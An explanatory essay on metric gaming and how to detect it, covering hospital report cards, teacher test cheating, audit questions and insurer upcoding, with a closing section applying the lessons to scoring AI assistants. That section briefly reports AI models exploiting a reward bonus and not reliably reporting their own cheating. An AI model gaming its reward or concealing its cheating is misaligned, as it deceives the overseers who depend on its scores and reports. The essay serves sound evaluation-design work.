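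*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why surgeons might avoid very ill patients despite the adjustment. A surgeon can see things that the state's database lacks, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. Weak surgeons do almost as well as strong ones on healthier patients, so they can hide the difference by avoiding sicker ones. And results vary more among very ill patients, so a few unlucky deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation even if the adjustment is right on average.

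To find out whether this happened, the researchers studied heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but a heart attack is an emergency, so patients usually go to whichever hospital is nearby. The study used the records of about 1.8 million patients on Medicare, the public insurance for Americans over 65, from 1987 to 1994. It compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states over the same years.

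The researchers judged how ill patients were by their hospital costs in the year before treatment. Between 1990 and 1994, these costs fell by 7% among bypass patients in the two reporting states and hardly changed among those elsewhere. Among heart attack patients, they rose by 8–9% in both groups of states. The people who might need surgery had therefore not become healthier, and surgeons were choosing the healthier patients among them.

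The overall bypass rate rose while this was happening, so a detector that checked only for a fall in that rate would have missed it. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year increased by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%, and the whole increase came from patients who had not been in hospital the year before. For sicker patients, the rate barely changed in the main analysis and fell by about 1 percentage point when the researchers used only neighbouring states for comparison.

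The report cards' apparent effect depended on which patients were counted. Among those who had a bypass, deaths within a year fell by about 1 percentage point, in line with earlier studies that praised New York's programme. Among all heart attack patients, deaths rose by 0.45 points from a base of 33%, a change at the edge of statistical significance. Patients who had been in hospital the year before did worse, and their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 points, a large increase relative to the average rate of 9.4%.

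The report cards also did some good, because more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues point out that their data cover at most the first four years of the programmes, which is too short for weak surgeons to leave the field or for hospitals to invest in improvement.

### Avoided patients or futile procedures?

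Some states later published death rates for angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a narrowed artery with a balloon or a small tube. Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012), in *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes*, compared 49,660 Medicare heart attack patients in three reporting states with 48,142 in seven nearby states that didn't report. In 2010, the shares who had angioplasty were:

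| Patients | Reporting states | Non-reporting states |
|---|---|---|
| All heart attacks | 37.7% | 42.7% |
| STEMI, a type that usually means a fully blocked artery | 61.8% | 68.0% |
| Cardiogenic shock (the heart can't supply the body) or cardiac arrest | 41.5% | 46.7% |

Massachusetts began reporting during the study, so the researchers could also compare its angioplasty rates before and after the change. The rate was 40.6% before reporting and 41.1% after, while in the non-reporting states it rose from 41.8% to 45.6%. Reporting may therefore have prevented a similar rise in Massachusetts, but the state's own figures would not have shown this without the comparison.

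Overall death rates did not differ between the two groups of states. Joynt and colleagues suggest that the missing procedures may have been futile ones that doctors stopped performing, or that doctors may have avoided patients who would have benefited. According to Medical Xpress' *Rates of procedures such as angioplasty lower in states with public reporting* (2012), the researchers said their data could not show which explanation was right. The article also reports that 13.5% of STEMI patients died within 30 days in reporting states, compared with 11.0% elsewhere, which favours the second explanation.

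Equal overall death rates are weak evidence that the procedures were futile. If 5% of patients missed a procedure that would have saved one in twenty of them, overall deaths would rise by only 0.25 percentage points. Even with 50,000 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 points, nearly as large as the rise itself.

Waldo, McCabe and colleagues (2015), in *Association between public reporting of outcomes with procedural management and mortality*, studied 84,121 heart attack patients and split them by treatment. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 29% lower in states with public reporting for those who had angioplasty and 30% higher for those who didn't. The same pattern can appear when nobody comes to harm, so it doesn't prove that reporting hurt patients.

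Suppose hospitals in a region see 1,000 heart attack patients and treat 500 of them. They then stop treating the 50 riskiest, 10 of whom would have died even with treatment. Without treatment, 10 of the 50 still die if it was futile for them, but 20 die if it was useful.

| | Before | 50 futile procedures dropped | 50 useful procedures dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among treated patients | 25 of 500 (5.0%) | 15 of 450 (3.3%) | 15 of 450 (3.3%) |
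| Deaths among untreated patients | 75 of 500 (15.0%) | 85 of 550 (15.5%) | 95 of 550 (17.3%) |
| Deaths among all patients | 100 (10.0%) | 100 (10.0%) | 110 (11.0%) |

Under both explanations, the published score improves by a third and deaths among untreated patients rise, so only total deaths can distinguish them. In Waldo and colleagues' data, the odds of death across all patients were 21% higher in reporting states, which suggests real harm. That conflicts with Joynt and colleagues' result, perhaps because the two studies covered different patients and counted deaths over different periods. Both studies also compare states that may differ in ways unrelated to reporting.

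Some doctors say they have turned down procedures because a bad outcome would hurt their published figures. In a survey of cardiologists in New York and Massachusetts, cited in *Public reporting of percutaneous coronary interventions* (Wang, Wadhera and Bhatt, 2018), 65% said they had done this at least twice. This figure doesn't show how many patients they turned down, or how many of those would have lived longer with treatment.

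### When the riskiest cases stopped counting

New York created something close to an experiment when it removed some of the riskiest patients from its reports. In 2006 it excluded those with refractory shock, which persists despite treatment. (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, date the exclusion of shock to 2008.) If the reports had been deterring doctors from treating these patients, treatment should have increased after the change. Deaths should not have fallen if the procedures doctors had been avoiding were futile.

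The trade magazine DAIC (2016) reports a study by McCabe and colleagues in which cardiologists in New York became 28% more likely to perform high-risk angioplasty, compared with 9% in other states. Deaths in hospital among heart attack patients with shock fell by 24% in New York, compared with 9% elsewhere. Clark (2016) notes in *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* that New York's treatment rate remained below that of the comparison states throughout.

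This is better evidence of harmful avoidance than any comparison between states at a single date. The remaining alternative explanation is that hospitals recorded borderline patients as being in shock, which the exclusion gave them a reason to do. Including these milder cases would have raised the treatment rate and lowered the death rate without any change in care. Wang, Wadhera and Bhatt report that independent reviewers found hospitals in reporting states exaggerating patients' risk factors, but that doesn't show that they did so here.

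A later exclusion had no visible effect. In 2010 New York stopped counting certain patients with cardiac arrest and coma. *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe, Waldo and co-authors, 2017) found that heart attack patients with cardiac arrest were 21% less likely to have angioplasty in New York than in comparison states before the change, and 18% less likely afterwards. Chance could explain the change from 21% to 18%, and deaths didn't clearly change either. The exclusion may have been too narrow to reassure New York's doctors, or they may perform fewer of these procedures for reasons unrelated to the reports.

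Doctors may even have been avoiding a penalty that hardly existed. Healio (2017) describes a New York study that recalculated the adjusted death rates with all shock patients included and found no significant change for hospitals or doctors. But the recalculation covers only patients whom doctors had agreed to treat, so it can't show how the scores would have changed if they had treated everyone.

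*Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) summarises reviews that found public reporting had mostly positive effects on patients, with large differences between studies. But any study that counts only treated patients has the problem shown in the table above, where the score improves whether or not total deaths fall.

Dranove and colleagues, like Wang, Wadhera and Bhatt, suggest scoring hospitals on everyone who arrives with a given illness. A hospital then gains nothing by withholding a useful procedure, because the patient counts toward its score either way. It could still gain by sending difficult patients elsewhere, but that is harder in an emergency.

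### Catching teachers who change answers

Unlike the hospital studies, the research on schools includes a detector whose alarms somebody checked. In 2003 the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt published a method for finding teachers in Chicago who had altered their pupils' answers on standardised tests. The city could place low-scoring schools on probation and make low-scoring pupils repeat a year, so teachers had reasons to cheat.

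Their algorithm combines two kinds of evidence about each class. One is an unexpected jump in scores that fades the following year, since pupils keep most of what they have learned but lose points that a teacher added by changing their answers. The other is suspicious answer strings, such as many pupils giving the same answers to the same run of questions, or getting hard questions right while missing easy ones.

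Neither a jump in scores nor an odd pattern of answers is convincing evidence of cheating alone. An excellent teacher also produces a jump in scores, and a class that has just studied fractions may answer the fraction questions alike. But in honest classes, the two signs should be largely unrelated. Suppose a city has 1,000 classes, and an analyst lists the 50 with the oddest jumps and the 50 with the oddest answers. If the lists are unrelated, only two or three classes should appear on both. If 20 do, cheating is a plausible explanation for about 17 of them. Jacob and Levitt used this kind of excess to estimate, without any confirmed cases, that cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary school classes a year.

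In 2002 Chicago let them test the method by retesting more than a hundred classes under controlled conditions. Some were suspected of cheating, some had made large gains without suspicious answers, and some were chosen at random for comparison. The suspected classes' scores fell by about a year's worth of progress, while the classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept nearly all of theirs. Flagging classes for large gains alone would have cast suspicion on some of the city's best teachers.

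The algorithm detects only crude cheating. It would miss a teacher who changed a few scattered answers on each sheet, or one who spent the year drilling pupils on old test questions, because neither would leave conspicuous strings of answers. Jacob and Levitt therefore call their estimate a minimum.

### Audit questions inside a test

In 2010, Daniel Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed a way to detect when teachers drill pupils for a test. Tests tend to repeat the same topics and question formats from year to year, so teachers can prepare pupils for them without teaching the wider subject. Koretz and Béguin suggested including some audit questions that cover the same material in less predictable ways. Pupils who have learned the subject should improve on both sets of questions, so a larger gain on the routine questions suggests drilling.

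| | Routine questions | Audit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the first year | 60% | 55% |
| Correct two years later | 75% | 60% |
| Gain | 15 points | 5 points |

In this invented example, the gains differ by 10 points, so two-thirds of the improvement on routine questions didn't carry over to the audit questions. The analyst has to compare gains rather than levels because the audit questions were 5 points harder to begin with.

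A gap of that size is less conclusive for a single class than it looks. With 25 pupils, 40 routine questions and 10 audit questions each year, the gap's standard error is about 5 points if answers are independent, and would be larger in practice. Across four such classes it falls to about 2.5 points. Audit questions are therefore better suited to judging schools or districts than individual teachers.

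The method also depends on the two sets measuring the same knowledge. If a new curriculum drops a topic that only the audit questions cover, a gap appears without any coaching. If teachers learn what the audit questions look like, they can coach for those too, and the gap closes while the inflation remains. A teacher who corrects the whole answer sheet raises both results equally, but Jacob and Levitt's algorithm might catch that teacher, so the two detectors cover different kinds of gaming.

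### Ranking without measuring

Metric gaming also occurs in health insurance, where nobody can repeat the test. The US government pays private insurers more for members with more diagnoses, so insurers gain by reporting illnesses that their members don't have, a practice known as upcoding. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimated cost of over $12 billion a year and examines which insurers auditors should visit first, since they can't check every one.

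In the study's model, each insurer has a true rate of some diagnosis, d*, and chooses which rate d to report. It picks the d that maximises

payment(d) − λ × cost(d − d*)

The number λ stands for how strongly the insurer is deterred from gaming, so the worst offenders have the lowest λ. With the simple choices payment(d) = d and cost(x) = x², the insurer reports d* + 1/(2λ). Chang and colleagues give an example with two insurers:

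| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 12% |
| Deterrence (λ) | 10 | 30 |
| Added by gaming | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lowest λ that fits the reported rate | 5 | 3.7 |

An auditor sees only the reported rates. Insurer 1's 10% could be entirely true, in which case its deterrence, λ, is infinite, or entirely invented, in which case λ is 5. Any value from 5 upwards fits, so the degree of gaming is only partly identifiable, for the same reason that an auditor can't infer quality from a score alone. Ranking insurers by the lowest possible λ is misleading, because it puts insurer 2 first even though that insurer games less and has sicker members.

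The auditor can rank the insurers by comparing them on the same people. With insurer 1's healthy members, insurer 2 would have reported 6.7% instead of 10%. Nobody can observe that figure directly, but the auditor can estimate it from members of insurer 2 whose ages and medical histories are similar to those of insurer 1's members. This is a standard causal effect estimate, with the insurer as the treatment. Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the insurer that reports more for the same people has the lower λ and therefore games more, though the auditor still can't tell how much either insurer games.

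The idea was tested on simulated data with 20 insurers whose members differed widely in health. An auditor who checked the seven insurers ranked highest by the best causal method would find, on average, 86% of the five worst offenders. Checking seven insurers chosen by a method that looks for unusual records would find 52%, and checking seven at random would find about 35%. Looking for unusual records works badly when gaming is common, because gamed records are then the normal ones. When all insurers had similar members, the causal method lost its advantage. The simulated data were also designed to meet every assumption of the causal method, and real data may not meet them.

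The Medicare case study is much weaker evidence. Because data on private insurers aren't widely available, the researchers ranked US states by how readily healthcare providers there diagnosed diabetes in similar patients, using a sample of 37,893 people. They had no record of which states gamed, so they checked the ranking against 104 statistics about each state's healthcare. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which other researchers suspect of more upcoding. But the strongest correlation was 0.29, and just one of the five was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even if none of the 104 statistics were related to the ranking, about five would pass that test by chance.

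The method also assumes that every remaining difference between insurers is gaming. A state whose doctors are better at finding diabetes would rank as a worse offender. A support company would have the same problem if it ranked several assistants by how rarely they escalate similar customers. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend running such rankings alongside existing audits for a while before anyone acts on the rankings.

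### What carries over to automated systems

The same statistical lessons apply whoever or whatever is being scored. A support company that judges its assistant on everyone who tried to get help is doing what Dranove and colleagues did with heart attack patients. The Massachusetts results are another reason for the company to keep a comparison group, because an intervention rate can stay flat when it should have risen. Jacob and Levitt's approach also works for any two signals that are unrelated in honest cases but move together when there is gaming, such as a sudden fall in escalations and a run of near-identical closing messages. The company would still need its own version of the retest.

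Some of the other evidence from hospitals and schools depends on people having reputations to protect. Wang, Wadhera and Bhatt describe a Michigan programme in which hospitals shared their results privately. Doctors there seemed less averse to high-risk patients than doctors in New York, probably because they didn't face public shame. A model in training responds only to the reward, so publishing its score doesn't affect it. Publication does affect the managers who decide which version to deploy, and they may prefer the one with the fewest escalations.

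The New York recalculation suggests that doctors also respond to penalties they only fear, whereas training responds to penalties that are in the reward. That makes automated gaming a little easier to anticipate, since engineers can read the scoring rule and list every outcome that loses points. But many cardiologists admitted turning patients away when researchers asked them, while the models in AISI's tests did not reliably report their own cheating.

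*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) discusses several ways to make gaming harder, including keeping a metric secret, choosing it after the work is done, and randomising the weights of its components. When the metric is applied to people, secrecy undermines trust and choosing the metric afterwards invites favouritism. An assistant is not entitled to know how its work will be marked, so a company can use hidden checks more freely than a school district can.

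But secrecy alone doesn't protect a metric from a model in training. Teachers can't coach for questions they have never seen, but the model in the CHERRL experiments learned to exploit a bonus nobody had told it about. A hidden check works only if it stays out of the training reward, and it becomes less reliable if engineers keep choosing whichever version of the model scores best on it.
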